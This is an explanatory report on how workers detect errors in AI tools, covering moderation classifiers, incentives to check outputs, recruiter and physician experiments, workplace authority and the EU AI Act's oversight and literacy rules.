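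### Deciding in advance where to trust a classifier

Workers can also use what they know about a classifier before any post reaches them. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked people to specify the kinds of comment on which they would trust a classifier. For example, a person searches for comments containing a certain word and checks whether the classifier's toxicity labels are right. If they mostly are, the person makes the word a rule, and the system then reports any comment that contains the word and that the classifier labels toxic.

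This turns knowledge of a specific system into a rule, so a moderator who notices that a classifier handles one type of comment well does not have to remember it during thousands of decisions. One good rule for Wikipedia comments was to rely on the classifier when a comment contained the word "you", because the classifier was good at telling a personal attack from an ordinary remark to someone. Reporting every comment with that word would have been useless.

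The main measure was precision:

precision = toxic comments reported / all comments reported

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 comments, of which 600 are toxic, so its precision is 60%. If a person's rules cover 400 of these comments and 320 of those are toxic, precision rises to 80%. But the rules leave out 280 toxic comments that the classifier found. In the experiment, the system took no action on comments outside the rules. A platform could instead send the other 600 flagged comments to moderators, who would have to sort 280 toxic comments from 320 harmless ones.

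The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers and analysed the results of 234. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the classifier's training data, and half with Reddit comments, which did not. Some participants wrote keyword rules without the classifier that reported every comment containing a chosen word.

In both settings, adding the crowdworkers' rules made the classifier significantly more precise. The combination also did better than ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the classifier was much weaker there. Even at a very strict threshold, only 58% of the Reddit comments it flagged were toxic.

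Of the 234 crowdworkers, 181 said they knew little or nothing about AI. They could still write useful rules because they could see how this classifier behaved on real comments. This is good evidence that knowing the specific system helps, although the study did not compare people who had been taught about AI with people who had not.

Some participants also saw a list of the words that most often influenced the classifier. The list helped them write rules faster, but on Reddit their combined rules were less precise than those of people who saw only the classifier's labels. The list did not show where those labels were right. For example, it included a common swear word that Reddit users often write without attacking anyone.

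A bad rule of this kind can do more harm than a moderator who misjudges one post, because it repeats the mistake on every post it covers. So someone has to keep checking samples of the posts these rules report, especially after the classifier or the users' language changes.

### When moderators disagree about the right answer

Even with time to check, moderators may not agree on which outputs are wrong. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found only two studies that had directly measured how often moderators disagree. Both gave moderators comments from large discussion forums on Reddit, where volunteers enforce the rules. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of comments in one study and 23% in the other. The moderators' judgements also differed from what had happened to the comments 28% and 26% of the time, respectively.

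A classifier's label can be wrong in several senses. It may break the written policy, as when a platform removes a reclaimed slur that its rules allow. A moderator who knows the policy and sees the whole post can correct that. The label may also reflect the wrong meaning of a local expression, and correcting that takes someone who knows the language and the community. Or one moderator may disagree with the label while a colleague agrees with it, based on a reasonable reading of a vague rule. The moderators then have to settle what the rule means before anyone can say whether the classifier made an error.

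General knowledge of AI helps most with the second problem, because a moderator who has it may know that classifiers can work less well in some languages. Li and colleagues cite research finding that Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring tool, often scores the same content higher in German than in other languages. A moderator who knew this would have reason to doubt high scores on German posts, but would still have to understand German to see which scores were wrong. Khullar and colleagues raise a similar concern about Gram Vaani's central team, which may lack the local knowledge to recognise misinformation or judge a contentious message. They suggest involving community volunteers, but had not yet tested this.

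Venire, a system that Koshy and colleagues built, uses past decisions to predict how each moderator on a team would vote on a case, and recommends a panel when a split is likely. In a simulation with a large set of toxicity ratings, sending about a third of cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. In a smaller test, where crowdworkers applied a real Reddit rule, 60% of cases had to go to a panel to get a similar result.

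In one version of the design, panel members could not see others' votes until they had cast their own. This matters because people who see the same verdict first may agree more without being more accurate. For example, if a classifier's label leads two moderators to make the same mistake, their employer will record better consistency.

Commercial moderators may have less freedom to discuss such cases. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report for the German government's development agency, GIZ, draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three consultations about content moderation and data work, such as labelling images for AI. It describes queues in which workers must finish one task before starting another and meet targets for speed, volume and accuracy. Workers who miss these targets may lose bonuses, work unpaid overtime or lose their jobs.

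One expert described a limit of 50 seconds per task, and another said moderators could not skip any of their "tickets". A participant in a consultation said workers were not allowed a single mistake. These are individual accounts, and GIZ does not measure how common these conditions are or how they affect error detection. Fifty seconds may be plenty for a short text post, since the Snapchat moderators averaged 18 seconds, but it may be too little to look through a set of images, translate a caption or find out what a phrase means locally.

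Strict accuracy targets are hard to justify where moderators often disagree. If an auditor checks 50 decisions and disagrees with the moderator on 23% of them, the higher rate in the Reddit studies, the auditor will record 11 or 12 mistakes even if both people have been careful. Professional teams with detailed policies may disagree less, but a rule that allows no mistakes would still punish moderators for some reasonable decisions. If the auditor also sees the classifier's label first, moderators may find it safest to agree with the label. A moderator who cannot skip a ticket also cannot leave a post in an unfamiliar dialect for a colleague who understands it.

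## Why do workers who could catch an error often fail to look?

A moderator with 50 seconds per post may know how to find an error and still not look for one. Checking takes time and effort, most checks find nothing, and the harm from a missed error often falls on someone else. These incentives help explain why a more accurate tool can leave just as many errors uncaught, and why training sometimes changes nothing.

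### When is a check worth making?

A worker who weighs costs against benefits will check an output when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the tool's error rate, d is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L is the worker's own loss from a missed error, and c is the cost of checking. (This d is a simple probability, unlike the d' of earlier sections.)

Suppose a worker loses 60 minutes to rework and complaints for each error she misses, and a check takes 2 minutes and finds half the errors. The table shows what happens when her employer buys a better tool, then tries two ways of getting her to check its output.

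| | p | d | c (minutes) | p × d × L (minutes) | Does checking pay? | Errors missed per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 10% | 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 | Yes | 5 |
| Better tool | 5% | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | No | 5 |
| Better tool, with training | 5% | 0.6 | 2 | 1.8 | No | 5 |
| Better tool, with the case record on screen | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes | 2.5 |

The better tool makes half as many errors, but the worker stops checking, so the same number get through. The employer saves 200 minutes of checking per 100 outputs. Training makes her better at finding errors, but she would start checking again only if it raised d above about 0.67. With the original tool, the same training would have cut missed errors from 5 to 4, so a course can reduce missed errors in one workplace but not in another, even if staff learn equally well.

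System-specific knowledge can also show a worker which outputs are worth checking. Suppose the better tool is wrong in 15% of one recognisable fifth of cases and in 2.5% of the rest. A check takes 2 minutes and saves an average of 4.5 minutes in the first group and 0.75 in the second. A worker who knows this can check only the first group, spending 40 minutes per 100 outputs and letting 3.5 errors through instead of the 5 she would miss without checking. If a general warning made her believe the error rate was 10%, she would check everything. She would catch 2.5 errors, saving 150 minutes, but the checks would take 200 minutes.

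Checking may still be a good use of the worker's time from a patient's point of view. If a missed error does as much harm to the patient as 600 minutes of lost work, each check is worth 15 minutes. The worker's own loss from a missed error, L, includes her concern for the patient and any penalty she faces, but it may be far smaller than the total harm.

By this formula, she will check only if her loss would be more than c / (p × d), which is 40 minutes when the tool is wrong 10% of the time, 80 minutes at 5% and 400 minutes at 1%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a similar result from an analysis by Bastani and Cachon: the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. It adds that even motivated supervisors can run out of time. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still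 rise by half.

The formula leaves out false alarms, in which a worker checks a correct output and rejects it. Training that mainly makes people suspicious can cause more of these errors and so make checking less worthwhile.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests a similar model on AI reviewers that checked drafts by another AI. The reviewer was told that looking up a line took 3 minutes and that missing an error would waste 10 hours. Nine lookups covered the whole draft, so a full check took 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27/600). The reviewer checked more when it knew that errors were more common, though not exactly as the model predicted. It caught 32% of errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In one experiment, the reviewer fixed the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. The reviewer missed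 errors because it did not look, but this is not direct evidence about people.

People do seem to make a rough version of the same calculation. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short, the task bored them or they were confident in the AI. Some chose to check less, but others did not notice at the time that they were doing so. Skipping checks is common. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, though the figure does not show how often they did this or whether the outputs were worth checking.

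### Do people work less hard with a better tool?

The best-known test of this idea is a field experiment with recruiters, reported in Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and picked out the candidates who were good enough at maths for a software job. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers.

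Recruiters in the experiment were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three AI tools, which were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. The instructions stated how accurate each recruiter's tool was. Everyone judged the first 4 applications alone, and those with a tool then practised with it on the next 8. After each of these 12 decisions, recruiters learned whether they had been right. The main results cover the last 32 applications, which recruiters judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

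The figures below are Dell'Acqua's adjusted differences added to the averages for recruiters without AI. The 1-to-10 score combines whether each decision was right with how confident the recruiter was in it.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
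| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The experiment gives much stronger evidence that people put in less effort with a better tool than that they make worse decisions. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Their one-point advantage in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and their advantage in scores is statistically borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

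Recruiters with the 85% tool took about as long as those with no tool, so the weaker tool may have made people work harder, rather than the stronger one making them work less. Recruiters with the weaker tool did not open significantly more sections of each application, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking or rereading.

By a rough estimate from the table, recruiters with the 75% tool rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations and 31% of its right ones, while those with the 85% tool rejected about 52% of the wrong ones and 22% of the right ones. The better tool's mistakes were probably harder to spot, so effort may explain only part of this gap.

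Recruiters whose tool was 85% accurate also made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Over 32 applications, they rejected about six correct recommendations and accepted about two wrong ones. They were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation.

In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, a person who makes an effort always reaches the right answer. If the tool is useless, the person investigates every case and makes no mistakes. A perfect tool also leads to no mistakes. With a tool in between, the person accepts its more confident recommendations and so repeats some of its errors. Under this assumption about effort, underrating the tool never does harm. But extra effort often failed for the Estonian students, who seldom found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one from ChatGPT.

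The results also suggest how familiarity with AI affects checking. About 30% of the recruiters said they had used AI advice in recruiting before. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate recruiters were with each tool than similar recruiters without AI.

| | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used AI advice in recruiting | 4.6 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Had not | 1.9 | 2.3 | 14.3 |

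Recruiters who were familiar with such tools gained more from the weak one and less from the strong ones, as did those with more recruiting experience. Both groups seem to have relied more on their own judgement, which helps only when the tool is poor enough. But the groups were small, the paper does not test whether the differences between them could be due to chance, and recruiters who had used AI did not necessarily know how it works.

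### What makes checking so costly?

Checking an output takes more than time. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes a "verification burden" with three parts in an article for The Conversation, which the Kansas Press Association republished as *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026).

The first reason is cognitive. It is generally harder to know when to stop checking a report than when to stop writing one, because the checker doesn't know whether the report contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. This difficulty is greatest when AI helps people produce work that they could not have done themselves and cannot easily judge.

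The second part is time, because finding an error starts a new round of correcting and rechecking. The third is motivation, because creating something produces visible progress, while a check may show only that nothing was wrong. In the example above, a worker who checked every output of the better tool would find no error 97.5% of the time, and the chance of finding none in 20 checks in a row is about 60%.

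Feigh writes that people are less likely to fix a mistake when fixing it takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a more mixed result from an experiment in which 2,784 online participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while others could just mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a figure accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though a fuller analysis found no significant difference. The extra work seems to have made people need more evidence before rejecting a figure, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

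Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. Other rewards might still work, because this bonus was small and most people could not win it. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so participants had good reason to check even without a bonus.

Some errors were also hard to recognise however long people looked. Participants correctly handled 82% of figures that contained a typing error, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count. Rewarding people can get them to look, but they still need the knowledge to recognise such an error.

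Participants who were sceptical of AI and automation missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. More than half of the figures were wrong, so a participant who doubted a figure was likely to be right.

Workers may also misjudge how long checking takes. Feigh cites a randomised 2025 trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% is out of date. The misjudgement still matters, because people who do not notice the time checking takes will not ask for it.

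An explanation from the tool can reduce the effort of checking, but only if it gives the worker something easy to verify. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make advice easier to check. A sepsis alert that links to the abnormal blood test may do this, whereas a general paragraph about how the model works leaves the nurse to find the test herself.

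Employers can also make checking harder without meaning to. One example is the call-length targets that British and Greek call-centre workers describe in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026). The problem may grow if heavy checking drives experts to resign. Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *Like drinking from a firehose* that junior replacements may trust AI more and sign off its work faster.

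### How do workers behave when others can see them using AI?

Workers also care about how they look to the people who judge them. On the Allegheny child-protection hotline, managers reviewed how often staff overrode the tool, and some staff felt pressure to agree with it. In a field experiment, by contrast, workers faced pressure not to take the AI's advice when an evaluator could see how often they followed it.

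In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get a second job at double the pay, based partly on ratings by a human resources specialist. Almog told some workers that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, and told others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

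| What the specialist could see | Accuracy only | Accuracy and reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Both differences are statistically significant. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. They also got no better at choosing when to switch. They took less advice, and because the advice was good, they made more mistakes.

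Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong record did not solve the problem. Their choice of public feedback suggests they feared that using AI would make them seem unsure of their own judgement. Workers could choose whether a review on their profile would highlight their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. More than twice as many chose confidence when the review would also reveal how much they had used AI than when it would not.

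The workers' fear of being marked down for using AI may have been justified. Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers. These raters marked people down slightly more for taking the AI's advice three extra times than for getting one extra answer wrong, even though their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner.

The Allegheny staff and the Upwork workers responded to different measures. Staff have a reason to agree with the tool if their manager counts overrides, and to disagree with it if the manager counts agreement.

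Being judged for using AI can also stop workers from learning from one another. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, IT and human resources who regularly used generative AI at work. These workers learned useful things when colleagues shared what they knew, but they also saw removing the signs of AI from their work as proof of expertise, which made sharing less likely.

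When workers hide their use of AI, errors may be harder to catch. A worker who has found that a chatbot invents refund rules can't easily warn her colleagues without admitting that she uses it. And a supervisor who doesn't know that AI wrote a letter has no reason to look for the mistakes AI tends to make. Xia and colleagues did not measure errors, so these effects are plausible but unproven. The Allegheny screeners, by contrast, discussed surprising scores openly, which is partly how they learned what influenced the scores.

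### Who has the authority to correct an error?

A worker gains little from finding an error that she cannot correct. If a is the chance that her correction will take effect, the condition for checking becomes

p × d × a × L > c

With the original tool in the example above, a check was worth 3 minutes. If only half of her corrections take effect, a check is worth 1.5 minutes, less than the 2 minutes it takes.

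In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used and found three arrangements of authority and responsibility. The physicians received suggestions but made the final decision. Bank staff had to explain loan decisions that software had made. In restaurants and offices, software assigned work or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow.

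The bank staff had the clearest mismatch between accountability and authority. One described being "the person sitting in front of the customer" when the system had made the decision. Two others said the system could miss important context, such as a bankruptcy caused by medical bills or a natural disaster. They had the domain knowledge to question a refusal in such a case, but the system gave them little way to record an exception or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for outcomes even though authority over them has shifted partly or fully to AI. According to Feigh, the engineer David Woods described a similar problem in 1985. Feigh argues that workers who remain accountable must have the time, training and authority to check.

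Workers who do have authority may still find it safer to agree with the AI. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that after the AI makes a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Suppose a worker loses only 20 minutes if she follows a wrong output, because she can blame the tool, but 60 if she overrides a correct one. To lose the least time on average, she should override only if she is more than 75% sure the output is wrong. If she is 60% sure, she loses an average of 12 minutes by following it and 24 by overriding it. So she accepts an output she thinks is probably wrong, as Melissa Beebe did.

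Workers in the three arrangements also need different information. A radiologist who made the final decision wanted a warning when the software's performance might be limited, for instance by the thickness of the image slices or a scan unlike its training data. Such a warning would give him a reason to doubt a particular result. The bank staff needed reasons they could pass on to customers, and the workers whose tasks were assigned by software wanted to see whether it treated people fairly over time.

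The study helps explain why staff with the relevant knowledge may not use it. Its sixteen interviews cannot show how common these arrangements are, and it did not measure how many errors anyone caught.

### How can workers learn without feedback?

Workers learn much of what is useful to know about a tool by seeing where it fails, and to see that they have to find out what happened afterwards. Suppose a call handler's software is wrong once a shift. If she learns the outcome of one call in ten, she will hear about one error every ten shifts. If the errors are spread evenly over five kinds of call, she will hear about each kind once every 50 shifts.

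The feedback a call handler gets may also be one-sided. An ambulance crew may complain to her about a needless journey, but a caller who wrongly received first-aid advice may go to hospital without anyone telling her. She could conclude that the software is too cautious, even if it also misses serious cases.

Workers who have stopped checking may not notice when checking becomes worthwhile again. A worker who checks regularly can estimate the value of doing so from how often she finds an error. In the earlier example, the better tool cut that rate to 2.5% of checks, so she had good reason to stop. If a software update later raises the error rate to 15%, a check will be worth 4.5 minutes and she should start again. But without checking, she may not learn of the change until an error causes visible trouble. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* became more careful only after an AI cited an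 article that did not exist, which the participant said "snapped me out of it".

People may learn nothing from seeing errors if nobody tells them they are errors. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the first three figures were all wrong for some participants and all correct for others, and nobody told them which. Whether those figures were wrong or correct made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the next seven. Participants may not have noticed the early errors, may have already made up their minds about AI, or may have judged each figure separately.

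The recruiters got feedback during practice but showed little sign of improving further once it stopped. Dell'Acqua writes that those with the 75% tool learned to work with it better, but they may have done most of that learning during practice. In the 32 applications without feedback, their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 percentage points in the first half and 3.1 in the second.

Feedback that the tool was right can also mislead people if the tool gave a wrong reason. Spitzer and colleagues asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Some had no help, some had AI advice alone, and others had advice with either correct or incorrect explanations. People given incorrect explanations with correct advice did worse both while they had the AI's help and later, when they identified buildings alone. Their accounts of how to do the task also showed flawed reasoning.

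The task required no knowledge of architecture, so an experienced nurse might resist a false explanation better than the participants did, but a trainee might not. If a sepsis alert is correct but highlights an irrelevant measurement, learning that the patient did have sepsis could persuade the trainee that the measurement matters. She would then be less able to spot a wrong alert later, and good results from the tool would give her no reason to suspect it.

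## What else can employers change, and what does the law require?

Employers can also change the screen workers look at and the order of the work. Both changes have improved people's results in recent experiments, but neither experiment clearly shows that people got better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. European law sets requirements for AI literacy and human oversight, but the oversight requirements do not apply yet.

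### A traffic light for each case

An earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues showed that wrong advice still misleads physicians trained in AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which they posted in June 2026, reports a trial of two cues shown with the advice. The 72 physicians, also trained in AI, assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Physicians randomly assigned to see the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw no cues (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

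One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which stayed the same for all six cases. The other was a rating of the recommendation for that case, shown as a number and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. GPT-5.1 had also written the recommendation, so only two of the three ratings came from a different model.

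The table shows how this would work for a wrong recommendation if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%. The ratings are invented.

| What the raters notice | Confidence ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models see the error | 20, 40, 95 | 52 | Red |
| One model sees it | 50, 95, 95 | 80 | Red |
| One model has a slight doubt | 80, 95, 98 | 91 | Orange |
| No model sees it | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | Green |

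Averaging stops one overconfident model from determining the colour on its own, but it doesn't help when all three make the same mistake. The physician then sees a wrong recommendation and a light that supports it. If each model missed 20% of errors, all three would miss the same error 0.8% of the time if their misses were unrelated, and 20% of the time if they always missed the same errors. For models that learned from similar text, the rate is probably somewhere in between.

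The trial may overstate how well the light would work in practice. The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice it might never have given. In a hospital it would be rating its own mistakes, which it is more likely to rate as correct. If it gave one of those mistakes 100% in the example above, the other two models would have to average less than 85% to turn the light red.

The trial also can't show which cue helped, because the same physicians saw both. The accuracy figure works like a general warning, whereas the light differs from case to case and so could help physicians tell wrong advice from right. To separate their effects, researchers would need one group that sees both cues, one that sees neither, one that sees only the accuracy figure, and one that sees only the light.

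The 7.6-point gain is also an average over all six cases. If the cues made no difference when the advice was right, physicians gained about 15 points on the three cases with errors. But they may have gained more on those cases and lost points on the others by rejecting good advice that came with a red light. The registration included a plan to compare results across the colours, which would help show how physicians used the light.

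A good light would also change which checks are worth making. In the earlier example, the worker's better tool is wrong 5% of the time. She loses 60 minutes for each error she misses, and a 2-minute check finds half the errors. Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Red light | No red light |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 130 | 870 |
| Wrong outputs | 35 | 15 |
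| Average time saved by a check | 8.1 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

Without the light, checking wasn't worth the effort for her, so all 50 errors got through. With it, she would check the 130 red outputs and catch about 17 errors. But a conscientious colleague who checked everything before the light was added caught 25. If the light leads him to check only the red outputs too, he will miss more errors than before. An employer therefore needs to know how much staff already check before it adds a light.

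### Who goes first, the worker or the AI?

Employers can also decide when workers see the AI's analysis and how they must respond to it. The tutors and laypeople who judged praise for students were better at spotting GPT-4's errors when they answered before seeing its label. This suggests asking staff for their own view first, at least in difficult cases, though this takes time that a call handler may not have.

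Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, tested a more structured approach. They asked 800 online participants to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation from a set of 15 documents. Professional negotiators have a standard framework for this: they list where the parties agree and disagree, look for the interests behind each side's stated position, and decide what their own organisation cannot give up. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four ways of working:

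- reading the documents and taking notes without AI
- doing the same with an ordinary AI chatbot
- starting from an AI analysis that already filled in the framework
- starting from an empty framework, which the AI filled in as the participant asked about each part.

Participants then answered written questions with their notes and transcripts, but without the AI or the documents. The researchers scored how much of a thorough preparation the answers covered, using criteria that negotiators had developed. People with any form of AI covered more than people without it, and people with either version of the framework covered more than those with the chatbot.

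The two versions led to similar coverage, but people used them differently. Those who started with an empty framework asked for a wider range of analysis and found the work less effortful than those who started with a finished framework. People using the chatbot were more likely to send a passage from the documents without asking for anything.

Even with the framework, requests to verify or challenge the AI's analysis stayed uncommon, and coverage of the risks in a proposed deal did not improve. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research on the related problem that people attend to what a decision aid lists and overlook what it leaves out. Their experiment did not measure how many false statements people caught, and it did not require participants to be negotiators.

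Ma and colleagues argue that AI literacy cannot replace the design of the work. Literacy and lessons in writing prompts can help people operate an open-ended chatbot, but each person still has to work out what the task requires, which parts to give to the AI and what to ask for. Designers can do much of this once for everyone. The results support the argument as far as coverage goes, since people did better even though they had no lesson on AI. But no group received training, so the results do not show that design works better than training.

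There is still a good case for training alongside a structured workflow, because someone has to know the workflow's gaps and recognise when a case falls into one. NHS Pathways is such a workflow, but it could not correct the operator's choice of script in the call about Christine Clegg.

Employers can also design workflows to make sure that people use what they have learned. Staff at the Chinese power company knew that their assistant sometimes entered an address wrongly, which could send a job to the wrong supply unit. Their employer could add a required step to the form, so that staff had to read the address back to the customer before submitting it. New staff would then check the address even before they learned that the assistant could get it wrong.

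Researchers could test this combination by planting false statements in the AI's analysis. One group of participants would have to open the source of each important claim, a second would learn what kinds of claim the AI tends to get wrong, a third would do both, and a fourth would do neither. If the lesson helped only those who had to open the sources, employers would have to require that step to get much from the lesson.

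### What does an overseer need besides knowledge?

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that an effective overseer must meet, taken from earlier work by Sterz and others. Overseers need enough knowledge to recognise a risk, but they also need the power to intervene, control over their own actions (which tiredness can weaken) and the motivation to do the job properly.

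Faas and colleagues also ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers.

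Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add organisational conditions, such as enough time and clear responsibilities. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so.

These frameworks are mostly arguments about what ought to matter. The table compares their main conditions, other than knowledge, with evidence from the studies covered here.

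| Condition | Tested in an experiment? | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the result | No | Bank staff and nurses describe going along with outputs they doubted |
| Independent information | Partly | Allegheny staff made good decisions despite wrong scores when they had the family's records, but in Ohio State's simulation contrary data on the screen did little to help |
| Time and manageable workload | No | Workers say they check less when they are short of time |
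| Motivation | Yes | A small bonus for accuracy made no difference, and freelancers made more mistakes when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI |
| Cues on the screen | Yes | Physicians scored 7.6 points higher with two cues together |
| A clear role and colleagues to consult | No | Workshop participants asked for both, and NHS 111 handlers sought help more readily at some sites than at others |

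"No" means only that none of these studies randomly varied the condition and counted the errors people caught. Authority and time are the most important gaps because workers mention them so often and employers can change both. Researchers could easily test the effect of time by giving call handlers the same recorded calls with either a long or a short queue. Authority would be harder to test because people in a simulation know that nobody will discipline them for an override.

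The person at the screen also cannot catch some errors. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers. In hospital imaging, for example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance across many patients, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. Someone has to look across many cases to find faults such as the false zeros on the Allegheny hotline or the posts that a moderation classifier fails to flag.

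### What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It distinguishes "providers", which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from "deployers", which use them in their work. A hospital that buys a sepsis model is a deployer. The Act has a general rule on AI literacy and stricter rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights.

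| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design them so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions for use and assign suitable people to oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

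The dates and the current wording of Article 4 come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Article 4 originally required employers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the amending law, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. Employers must still consider what their staff already know, the setting in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect. A lesson on one triage tool for the nurses who use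 it would address these factors better than a general course on AI.

The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closer to error detection. A provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions and unexpected results, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system, and they should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

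Awareness is probably the weakest of these protections, because general warnings have had mixed results. Giving workers the power to reverse an output removes an obstacle that Melissa Beebe described, but they also have to feel safe using it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers, as deployers, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Like the research on oversight, it treats training as one requirement among several. But it does not set a level of competence or a way to measure it.

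Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Providers are the ones who must make awareness of the bias possible. The division matters because a provider usually knows most about the kinds of case its model gets wrong, while the employer, as deployer, decides how long a nurse has to look at an alert and what happens to her if she overrides it.

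The amending law postponed Articles 14 and 26 without rewording them. They apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses that includes software for sorting CVs, credit scoring and emergency triage. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using an older CV-sorting tool without meeting the rules. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

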